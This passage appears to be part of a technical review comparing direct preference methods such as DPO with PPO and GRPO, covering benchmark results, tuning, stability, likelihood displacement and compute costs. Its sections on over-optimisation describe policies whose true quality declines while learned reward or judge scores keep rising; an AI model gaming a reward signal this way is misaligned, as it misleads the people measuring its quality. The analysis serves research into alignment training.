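*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reward-free methods with similar amounts of tuning. Every method started from a supervised model and was tested with at least six values of β and four learning rates. This required adding a β to the losses of ORPO and a similar method, ASFT, and moving their supervised fine-tuning into a separate stage. The separate stage raised ORPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%.

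On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, and ASFT had 87.2%. There was also no clear winner with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. With Llama 3.1 8B, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO scored 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard, while APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT scored 13.5% to 17.3%. The methods fell into the same two groups with Mistral 7B.

The first group uses pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The second uses pointwise losses, which push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. Suppose the scores are 5 and 2. The pairwise loss −log σ(5 − 2) is about 0.05, which leaves little to learn from this pair. ASFT's pointwise loss, −log σ(5) − log σ(−2), is about 2.13, because the rejected response still has a positive score. Lowering both scores by 3.5 cuts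 the pointwise loss to 0.40 but leaves the ranking and the pairwise loss unchanged.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods use some of a model's capacity on such shifts instead of on learning harder comparisons. On an easy task the model has capacity to spare, and on a very hard one neither kind of loss works well, so the difference appears mainly at intermediate difficulty.

Within the pairwise group, changing the loss made little difference. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* also found that none of 19 variants, each trained with five random seeds, improved on DPO by a statistically significant margin. Only SimPO differed significantly, and it did worse, scoring 38.2% on GSM8K against DPO's 49.8%.

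SimPO's poor result may come from the shared settings, a β of 0.1 and a target margin γ of 0.5. To reach that margin, the preferred response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected response's by 0.5/0.1 = 5, which means its tokens must be about 150 times as likely on average. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO, it did as well as the other pairwise methods.

### Tuning, judges and response length

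Tuning can change a method's score by more than the usual gap between PPO and DPO. In the summarisation test, Gorbatovski and colleagues raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0 by adjusting only β. The first DPO paper did almost no tuning of DPO and still found it better than PPO, while Xu and colleagues put considerable effort into PPO and found the reverse. Their conflicting results are less surprising because neither study put equal effort into both methods.

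The judge's instructions can also change which method wins. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 which summary was better, it preferred DPO to PPO 47% of the time, and it favoured longer, more repetitive summaries. When they also asked which was more concise, the figure rose to 54%, closer to the human raters' 58%. The human result is noisy too, because raters agreed on only 65% of these comparisons.

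A judge model can give higher scores to policies trained on similar judgements. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, and AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also use GPT models as judges. A method that fits those labels more closely may score higher without being better for human users. Ivison and colleagues found that further PPO training could keep raising AlpacaEval scores while lowering scores on GSM8K and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. When training stops can therefore affect which method appears better.

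Raheja and Pochhi describe growth in response length as a problem for preference methods in general, both reward-based and reward-free. Adjusting for length can reverse a ranking. In one test by Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO beat ORPO on AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate by 20.0% to 17.8%, but ORPO led by 24.1% to 23.4% after the adjustment, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

Tests with exact answers need no judge, but they can measure formatting instead of ability. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, an untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% on GSM8K when its answers had to follow a strict format and 62.9% when the scoring program accepted other formats.

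## Evidence on training stability

Papers on direct methods often take it for granted that reinforcement learning is unstable and that DPO avoids the problem. Yang and colleagues, for instance, name instability as one reason researchers moved from RLHF to DPO. The word "stability" can refer to four different properties:

- **Sensitivity to settings:** how much the result changes with the batch size, β, the starting model or the choice of data.
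- **Variation between seeds:** how much the result changes when a developer repeats the same run with different random numbers.
- **Decline with longer training:** whether answers start to get worse while the training objective keeps improving.
- **Behaviour outside the data:** what happens to the probability of responses that no comparison covers.

A method can work well at its default settings and still produce worse answers if training runs too long.

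### Sensitivity to settings

An experiment by Xu and colleagues supports PPO's reputation for being hard to tune. They started with a standard implementation and a batch size of 64, then added three changes one after another. The table gives a reward score for Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues, and the percentage of APPS programming problems that Code Llama 34B solved with five attempts.

| Training | Dialogue reward | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
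|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Basic PPO cut the score on introductory programming problems to less than half the supervised model's. Advantage normalisation recovered most of the loss. It rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the size of an update no longer depends on the scale of the rewards.

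Larger batches help when success is rare. If 2% of sampled programs pass their tests, a batch of 64 contains no passing program about 27% of the time, whereas a batch of 512 almost always contains several. The last change slowly updates the reference model as a moving average of the policy's weights. Xu and colleagues argue that a frozen reference can keep the policy too close to the supervised model on difficult tasks. With a moving reference, however, the KL penalty no longer limits the policy's total distance from the original model.

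The same three changes raised the dialogue score only from 0.706 to 0.718, so PPO's sensitivity depended heavily on the task. Because the programming rewards came from test cases, errors in a learned reward model can't explain the collapse, which came from the optimiser and its settings.

DPO was more sensitive than PPO to its starting model and data. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiments, DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time when it started from a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Fine-tuning that model on safe responses from the preference dataset before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses helped further, as did removing pairs with two safe ones. PPO gave safe answers more than 99% of the time from either starting model, but it was well tuned, so this result may not apply to PPO in general.

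### Decline with longer training

Researchers first measured reward over-optimisation in methods that use an explicit reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled comparisons, a second reward model learned from the labels, and the policy trained against the second model's scores. This made it possible to track true and learned reward together without paying for human labels. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

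R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The constants a and b depend on the size of the learned reward model and the amount of data it trained on.

The curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to its starting level at log d = a/b. Between those two points d grows by a factor of e, so the KL divergence grows by a factor of about 7.4. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, quality peaks at a divergence of about 20, and all the improvement is gone at about 148. The learned score can keep rising throughout, so it can't be relied on to detect the decline.

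DPO's results decline in a similar way, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. SLiC is a direct method whose loss is max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin in implicit reward. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

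Win rates rose with the KL divergence at first and then fell. When β was small enough to allow a large divergence, most 6.9B models performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. The 1B model began to decline almost immediately. IPO kept the divergence lower than DPO did at the same β, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' curve also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the match doesn't show that the same process occurs in both families.

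Part of the decline comes from superficial features such as length. The implicit rewards of weaker models followed response length more closely. Penalising length changed the relation between divergence and win rate but didn't prevent the decline.

The usual training statistics, loss and implicit reward accuracy, had little relation to the win rate for models of the same size, so they were little help in deciding when to stop. A developer therefore has to generate and judge answers during a DPO run, just as with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues did not train a PPO model, so their results don't show whether reward-based or reward-free methods decline sooner.

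### Why the preferred response can become less likely

Another failure of DPO is that its loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose β is 0.1 and training starts with log-probabilities of −20 for the preferred response and −22 for the rejected one. The policy equals the reference at this point, so the loss is 0.693. Later in training, the log-probabilities are −25 and −35. The implicit reward has fallen by 0.5 for the preferred response and by 1.3 for the rejected one, which gives a margin of 0.8 and a loss of about 0.371.

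The loss has almost halved, but the preferred response is now about 148 (e⁵) times less likely than before. Log-probabilities of −19 and −29 would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. Probabilities sum to 1, so any probability the two responses lose must go to other responses. The displacement is benign if those other responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

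DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response even though its gradient contains a term that raises it. The preferred and rejected responses share the model's parameters, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the other's. To choose a token, a language model compares its internal vector for the text so far with a stored vector for each token. A DPO step moves the internal vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, which raises the score of every token whose stored vector points that way.

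Suppose the model should prefer "No" to "Never", and that the stored vectors have coordinates of 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never" along the direction in which "No" and "Never" differ. A one-unit step in that direction raises the raw score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers the scores of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2.

| Token | Probability before | Change in raw score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
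| No | 0.80 | −1 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.10 | −2 | 0.02 |
| Yes | 0.10 | +1 | 0.47 |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but most of the lost probability has gone to the opposite answer.

Razin and colleagues also found that the preferred answer lost probability in real models, even when they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell even more, from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability went to variants of "yes" with different spacing or capitals.

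For longer responses, their theory leads to a similarity score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²,

and a higher value predicts more displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. The higher a group's score, the more its preferred responses lost probability, while in the groups with low scores the preferred responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

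In the most worrying result, safety training made models refuse unsafe prompts less often. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to every unsafe prompt, then used DPO to train them to prefer refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on new prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered that of the preferred one. Because the models wrote these answers themselves, the result shows that using data close to the policy's own output doesn't prevent displacement.

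Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy can minimise the DPO loss while giving every preferred response almost no probability. This extends the earlier example from one comparison to many separate pairs.

The paper also analyses a very simple model that ignores word order. Its vocabulary has five words, the preferred sentence is "the film is good" and the rejected sentence is "the film is bad". Training raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount. Once each score has changed by 2, the preferred sentence is about 55 times as likely as the rejected one, but its probability has fallen from 0.0016 to 0.0006. "Good good good good" now has a probability of 0.24. A real language model takes context into account, so this example only illustrates how learning a correct preference can lead to degenerate text.

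A fall in the likelihood of preferred responses is often harmless, and some fall is expected. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses, which therefore resemble its own samples. Averaged over samples from the reference policy, log(π/π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start of training and negative for any other policy. In the three-response example used to derive DPO, even moving to the optimal policy lowers this average by 0.47. In the summarisation experiments, win rates first improved as the preferred responses lost probability, then worsened as the probability fell further. Razin and colleagues also think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record.

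### Responses outside the data

The coverage proofs showed that DPO's loss doesn't limit the probability of responses missing from the data. The consequences are easy to measure in a task with a strict output format. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, trained Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two numbers that control a loudspeaker's sound. The reward came from a map of listeners' preferences, built from about 90,000 reactions, rather than from a learned reward model. The table shows how often the models gave validly formatted answers to a new kind of request at different values of β.

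| β | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 94% | 100% | 98% | 10% |

GRPO's output stayed valid without a KL penalty. Each malformed answer it produced received a reward of −1 and became less likely. DPO's rejected responses could include malformed answers from the starting model, but not kinds of error that emerged only as the policy changed. GRPO's advantage therefore came from fresh samples and an explicit penalty for bad formatting. A learned reward model would give the same protection only if it scored malformed answers correctly.

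In the loss that Stylianou and colleagues give, β multiplies both log-ratios, so at β = 0 the loss is log 2 for every policy and has no gradient. The 0% score at that setting may therefore be that of an untrained model with a short prompt. The results at β = 0.1 are better evidence of a failure in training. The larger model's drop from 69% at β = 0.5 to 10% at β = 1.0 also shows that a stronger constraint isn't always safer. Stylianou and colleagues suggest that a large β can keep a model from learning the format.

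Reward-based methods also have a problem with unfamiliar responses. When the model samples new responses during training, any that the reward model scores too highly are reinforced. Rafailov and colleagues note that the KL penalty has not been enough to prevent this.

### Variation between seeds

There is little evidence on how much results vary randomly between runs. Xu and colleagues report one figure for each PPO configuration, with no measure of spread between runs. The earlier comparison of DPO variants used five seeds for each variant but did not include PPO.

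One reason to expect less variation between DPO runs than between PPO runs is that DPO runs from the same checkpoint use the same responses and differ mainly in the order of the pairs. PPO runs also differ in the responses they generate, and those differences affect what each policy generates in the next round.

Stylianou and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows how much scores vary with training settings and with the random seed. They trained a model with GRPO and then refined it with DPO, scoring answers from 0 for the worst to 1 for the peak of the preference map. The 1.5B model scored between 0.27 and 0.60, depending on how many samples per prompt the GRPO stage had used. With GRPO alone, the range was only 0.50 to 0.52. They repeated the best combination with four seeds and got an average of 0.58, close to the original 0.60. In this case the settings mattered far more than the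 seed, and the DPO stage accounted for most of the sensitivity to settings. The seed test covered only one configuration, so it doesn't establish how reward-based and reward-free methods compare.

### Remedies for direct methods

The simplest remedy for displacement is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss, −log π(y_w|x), to the DPO loss. In the example where the preferred response's log-probability fell from −20 to −25, the DPO loss fell by 0.322. A fine-tuning term with a weight of 0.1 would have added 0.5, so the combined loss would have risen. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding a fine-tuning term prevented the drop in refusals.

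Filtering the data worked better. Razin and colleagues adjusted the CHES score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, most of which paired a refusal with a harmful answer. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates well above the starting level. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the comparisons wastes a lot of work if people had to label them, although computing the scores takes only one pass through the data.

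Reward distillation addresses the lack of a floor by giving DPO a finite target. Fisch and colleagues tested it on 30,000 pairs of summaries, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary was preferred from 20% to 80%. The reward model that judged the final policies favoured longer summaries, so training data that favoured short ones was misleading. When the longer summary was preferred in half the pairs or fewer, all the distilled versions beat both DPO and IPO. The version distilled from five reward models, trained on data with different length biases, generally did best in that range. On ordinary helpfulness data, this version had only a small advantage over DPO, winning 49.7% of comparisons and losing 46.9%. An explicit reward model can therefore make training more robust without reinforcement learning.

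Liu and colleagues designed P²O, which adds PPO's clipping to the DPO loss, to let developers reuse the same data safely. A variant, PKTO, uses KTO's loss instead, with a baseline that rises as the policy drifts. The table shows results for GPT-2 on Anthropic's dialogues, with KL divergence from the reference measured per token.

| Method | Accuracy on new pairs | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.0% | 1.125 |
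| IPO | 48.7% | 0.865 |
| KTO | 52.7% | 2.764 |
| P²O | 54.7% | 0.871 |
| PKTO | 59.3% | 0.409 |

P²O drifted less than DPO but no less than IPO, and PKTO did best on both measures. The test used only 400 training pairs and 100 for evaluation, so differences of a few points in accuracy may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues' figures also contradict their claim that their two methods always take the top two places across three models and three datasets. On the reasoning dataset Orca, DPO outscored P²O by 0.77 to 0.63 with GPT-2-medium and by 0.80 to 0.73 with a 1B Llama model.

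Removing the clipping from P²O raised its KL divergence to about 61, whereas ordinary DPO, which has no clipping either, reached only 1.1. P²O multiplies each implicit reward by a probability ratio that can grow very quickly, and much of the instability that clipping controls comes from this ratio. This weakens Liu and colleagues' conclusion that clipping is the essential stabiliser. Even with clipping, training collapsed at five gradient steps per batch. Accuracy was best at three steps, although the theory had put the optimum at nearly seven.

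### In what sense DPO is more stable

DPO is more stable than PPO in that it has fewer parts that can fail during a run. It has no critic to train and no loop in which bad samples lead to worse updates. PPO with an ordinary batch size and no advantage normalisation halved a model's programming score, and DPO can't fail in a comparable way for those reasons. This mainly helps developers who can't do much tuning, and the advantage shrinks once PPO has the right settings.

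The claim does not hold for longer training, because both families over-optimise and neither objective can be used to tell when to stop. It is weakest for responses outside the data, where DPO can shift probability to answers that no comparison covers. A method that samples from the policy can at least detect and penalise such answers. Online DPO should also be able to do this because its pairs come from the current policy, but only if the labeller recognises the bad answers and the two responses in a pair differ enough.

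## Compute, memory and labelling costs

The networks that DPO leaves out also use memory and computing time. A rough calculation for a 7-billion-parameter model estimates how much they add, and measured run times show where such estimates are misleading.

### Memory

Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, a more precise copy of the weight takes 4, and the Adam optimiser's two running averages together take 8. A frozen network needs only the 2-byte weights. At 7 billion parameters, each trained network takes 112 GB and each frozen one takes 14 GB.

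| Method | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with stored reference scores | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward model | 140 GB |
| Online DPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward model | 140 GB |
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference, reward model | 252 GB |

PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO, and the critic accounts for 112 GB of the 126 GB difference. Dropping the critic, as GRPO does, cuts PPO's memory use by 44%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar reduction, close to half of a run's memory.

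The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes how to avoid loading DPO's reference model during training. Before each round, the developers computed and stored the reference model's log-probabilities for every response in the dataset. This works because the responses don't change during the round.

The factor of two assumes that all four networks are the same size. InstructGPT's reward model and critic had 6 billion parameters each, compared with 175 billion for its policy. At those sizes, by the same calculation, PPO would need 3,258 GB and DPO 3,150 GB, a difference of about 3%.

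These totals leave out activations (the intermediate values that training has to store) and the cache that speeds up generation. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the size of this cache for a standard network as 2(S + T)Ld numbers per response, where S and T are the lengths of the prompt and the response, L is the number of layers and d is the width of the network. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a prompt and a response of 1,024 tokens each need about 1.07 GB. Generating 64 such responses at once takes 69 GB. Offline DPO doesn't need this cache because it generates nothing during training.

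*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a PPO run with a 6.9-billion-parameter policy on a machine with eight 80 GB H100 GPUs. The software split the gradients and optimiser state across the GPUs but put a full set of weights on each one. By the count above, the policy and critic took about 52 GB per GPU. The two frozen networks would have raised this to about 79 GB, leaving almost no room for activations, so the developers moved those two networks to CPU memory.

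Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can remove most of the memory gap between PPO and DPO. It freezes the original network and trains only small matrices added to its layers. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that PPO with LoRA still used 53.2 GB for the models in a Llama 7B run, because it loaded four full networks. Switching off the added matrices turns the policy back into the reference model, so no separate copy is needed. Their version, Hydra-PPO, uses one underlying network for all four roles and needs 15.9 GB. DPO can recover its reference model in the same way, so it would need about 14 GB.

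Results on whether sharing a network affects quality were mixed. Hydra-PPO had a higher average win rate than ordinary LoRA-PPO with Llama 7B (55.5% against 50.7%) but a lower one with the smaller OPT-1.3B (52.3% against 56.6%).

### Arithmetic

Running a network with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as many, so training takes about 6N in total. The table gives the compute per response token when all the networks are the same size and PPO goes through each batch once.

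| Step | DPO | GRPO with a reward model | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the response | – | 2N | 2N |
| Run the reference model | 2N | 2N | 2N |
| Run the reward model | – | 2N | 2N |
| Run the critic | – | – | 2N |
| Train the policy | 6N | 6N | 6N |
| Train the critic | – | – | 6N |
| Total | 8N | 12N | 20N |

Each additional pass PPO makes over a batch adds 12N. A reward-based method also has to train the reward model once, which takes 6N per token of preference data.

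PPO uses 2.5 times as much compute as DPO per token, but the gap per prompt is smaller because DPO trains on two responses to each prompt, while PPO often generates only one. If every response has T tokens, DPO uses 16NT per prompt and PPO uses 20NT. Training the reward model on the same pairs adds 12NT, which brings PPO's total to 32NT, twice that of DPO.

The number of passes over the data can reverse this order. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO for three epochs, and the reward model and PPO for one epoch each. At equal response lengths, DPO requires 48NT of arithmetic and the whole reward-based pipeline requires 32NT, but DPO still finished far sooner.

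### Why generation is slow

A language model has to generate a response one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. When it trains on a finished response, it can process all the tokens at once.

Generation also leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle. To produce one token, the GPU has to read all 14 GB of a 7-billion-parameter model's weights from its memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so this takes about 4 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.014 milliseconds at the chip's top speed. A response of 1,000 tokens therefore takes at least 4 seconds to generate, while the arithmetic for training on it would take about 0.04 seconds.

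Generating responses in batches is more efficient because each read of the weights serves the whole batch. But each response's cache takes up memory, and a few long responses can delay the whole batch. *OPPO* (2025), a paper on speeding up PPO, measured GPU utilisation below 40% during generation on three types of GPU.

Limited memory can slow generation further. If a model doesn't fit on one GPU, several GPUs have to share each layer and exchange results for every token. *Performance Foundations* cites tests by the chip maker AMD in which a 7-billion-parameter model generated 2.3 to 4.3 times as much text per second when it ran whole on single GPUs as when it was split across two or four.

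### Measured run times

Ivison and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter models on Google TPUs. DPO took 9 hours on about 60,000 pairs. PPO took three days, after about 10 hours of reward-model training, so the reward-based pipeline took about nine times as long as DPO. They used two sizes of TPU cluster and don't say which one ran DPO. If it was the smaller one, the PPO stage used 16 times as many chip-hours as DPO, instead of 8 times.

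Generation took up more than 95% of PPO's training time. One attempt to speed it up used larger batches, so some responses came from a slightly outdated policy.

| Prompts per batch | Responses per prompt | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |
| 512 | 2 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 1 | 12 hours | 61.1 |

DPO scored 61.0 on the same benchmarks with the same preference data. The fastest PPO run took about as long as DPO, not counting the reward model, but lost nearly all of PPO's lead over DPO. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the results suggest that much of PPO's extra training time in this experiment went to keeping the responses up to date with the model.

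Among methods that generate responses during training, the optimiser has little effect on run time. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) timed several on a helpfulness dataset with two GPUs. PPO took 14.1 minutes per batch, GRPO 12.9, RLOO 12.7 and an iterative form of supervised fine-tuning 11.8. Dropping the critic cut run time by only about 9%, although by the count above, it should cut arithmetic by 40%.

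The parameter update sometimes takes longer than generation. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an on-policy training step that took 50.4 seconds for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Generation took 6.5 seconds of this and the parameter update took 37.1. In such a run, speeding up the update would save more time than speeding up generation.

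Some published training times can't be compared because the runs used different hardware. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) lists 106 minutes for a PPO run on an A100 GPU and 150 minutes for a DPO run with LoRA on an A40, a much slower GPU.

### The claim that PPO costs 4 to 8 times as much

Raheja and Pochhi estimate that PPO costs 4 to 8 times as much to train as supervised fine-tuning, and they recommend it only to developers who can afford that. They put DPO at 1.5 times the cost of supervised fine-tuning, so PPO would cost between 2.7 and 5.3 times as much as DPO.

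They give no source or measurement for these figures, and don't say whether "cost" means arithmetic, elapsed time or money. Supervised fine-tuning takes 6N operations per token, so by the count above PPO takes 3.3 times as many operations and DPO 1.3 times as many, both slightly below their figures. Their range is well below the gap in elapsed time that Ivison and colleagues found between PPO and DPO. The multiplier depends so heavily on batch size, response length and the number of epochs that a single range is of little use for planning.

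### Overlapping generation and training

In a simple reinforcement learning system, training waits until the whole batch of responses is generated. If generation takes 30 seconds and training 20, each step takes 50 seconds. An asynchronous system runs the two at the same time on separate GPUs, so each step could take as little as 30 seconds.

Overlap alone can at most halve the time of a step, and only when both stages take equally long. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) reports more than twofold speedups because its system also starts training on each response as soon as it is complete, instead of waiting for the slowest one in the batch. The overlap happens within a single training iteration, which keeps the method on-policy.

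Other systems generate responses with an older version of the policy instead of waiting for the latest update. This keeps the GPUs busier, but *OPPO* found that responses five steps out of date slowed PPO's progress and lowered the final quality. Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online DPO tolerated a much longer delay on maths, so the acceptable delay depends on the task and the method.

The same techniques apply to online DPO. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) describes an online DPO training system that can generate responses for the next update while the current update is still running. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the system also spent much less time on reward scoring than a widely used alternative, which had to split its models across GPUs to fit them in memory.

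### What changes when DPO goes online

Online DPO with a reward model has to generate and score new responses, so it loses most of DPO's speed advantage. It keeps some of the memory advantage because it has no critic.

Compute depends on how many responses the policy generates for each pair. Each response takes 2N operations per token to generate and another 2N per token to score, but only the two in the final pair go through the reference model and the training step. The table gives the number of operations per prompt, excluding reward-model training, when every response has T tokens.

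| Method | Responses generated | Responses used for training | Arithmetic per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 0 | 2 | 16NT |
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 20NT |
| Online DPO | 2 | 2 | 24NT |
| Online DPO | 8 | 2 | 48NT |
| Online DPO | 16 | 2 | 80NT |
| GRPO | 8 | 8 | 96NT |

Yi-Lightning's developers generated 16 responses to each prompt in their online DPO stage, which by this count takes four times as much arithmetic per prompt as PPO with one response. So although offline DPO takes the least arithmetic of the methods in the table, online DPO can take more than PPO. The comparison covers only one pass through the prompts, and a method that improves the model more with each prompt may need fewer of them.

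Training on fewer pairs reduces compute. *Less is More* (2025) used only 25% of the online data for iterative DPO and reached a length-adjusted win rate of 55.0% on AlpacaEval 2. But the policy still has to generate all the responses before this method can select among them. With eight responses per prompt, dropping three quarters of the pairs cuts the arithmetic by only 25%, from 48NT to 36NT. The total time probably falls by even less, because generation is the slow part.

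DOTA, a method from Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), chooses prompts before generating responses. It selects those whose response pairs would produce a large gradient, since a small gradient means the policy already fits the preference. Calculating the gradient exactly would require both the policy and the reference model. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two stay close during online training, so the reference model can be left out. A single forward pass through the current policy then gives a good enough estimate.

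In tests on three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using two datasets and 13 downstream tasks, DOTA cut total computation to a third of that needed to train on every prompt, without making the models worse. Training on a random third of the prompts would also take about a third of the computation, so the value of DOTA's selection depends on how much better it does than random choice. Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a different selection method in online DPO, which is a reason for caution about selection in general.

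### The cost of labels

Human labels can cost far more than computing. If a person who costs $20 an hour takes three minutes to compare two responses, each pair costs $1 and a dataset of 60,000 pairs costs $60,000. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the same money would pay for eight GPUs for 125 days.

Labelling cost doesn't by itself favour reward-based or reward-free methods, because a reward model and a DPO policy can train on the same preference pairs. One family may still need fewer labels to reach the same quality.

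The families differ more once training needs labels for new responses. A reward model can label them using 2N operations per token and no further human work, and a developer can reuse it for another policy. If people label the new pairs instead, every round of online DPO needs more paid work. A reward model may still need new human comparisons as the policy's responses move away from the reward model's training data.

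An AI judge is usually much cheaper than a person, but it still needs compute. A judge with 70 billion parameters needs ten times as much arithmetic per token as a reward model with 7 billion. If it labels the pairs in online DPO with two responses per prompt, the arithmetic per prompt rises from 24NT to at least 60NT, where N is still the size of the policy. A judge that writes out its reasoning needs even more, because it generates text as well as reading it.

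*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that AI feedback can amplify the labelling model's biases. But cheaper labels aren't necessarily worse. Ivison and colleagues got better results from UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels than from any human-labelled dataset, although GPT models also judged some of the benchmarks.

They also found that paying for responses from stronger models may be unnecessary. They split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the responses and trained on 10,000 pairs from each group. The average score was 57.3 with responses from the strongest models, 58.1 with the middle group and 57.5 with the weakest. The choice of prompts made a larger difference than the strength of the models.

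### The cost of tuning

The time for one successful run doesn't include the runs a developer needs to find good settings. For DPO, Ivison and colleagues tried three values of β and three learning rates, or nine combinations. Nine full runs of 9 hours each would take 81 hours, almost exactly as long as training one reward model and running PPO once.

The search for PPO settings also covered four strengths of KL penalty, several batch sizes and up to three epochs of training. Four full PPO runs would take 12 days, although all four could use the same reward model. The actual search probably took less time, because it used pilot experiments. Training PPO for more than one epoch brought no benefit and sometimes made the run collapse, so some of the computing time went into failed runs.

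A research project can use much more compute than it takes to train any one of its models. *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports about 80,000 GPU-hours on H200 chips for all its experiments, which used GRPO on maths, code and tool use. It limited each run of an 8-billion-parameter model to 40 hours. If each run used eight GPUs, the total would be enough for 250 runs of that length.

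These costs also affect what counts as a fair comparison between PPO and DPO. With run times like those of Ivison and colleagues, PPO gets about eight times as much computing time if both methods get the same number of tuning runs. If they get equal computing time instead, a developer can try about eight DPO settings for every PPO setting.

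## What model developers report using

Developers choose a method with these costs in mind, and many describe their choices in technical reports. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which used PPO with a reward model, was the early template. According to Lambert, ChatGPT was widely known to use a variant of PPO, and many early projects built on that. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) lists the post-training stages of later models. Meta's Llama 2 (July 2023) went through several rounds of rejection sampling followed by PPO, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

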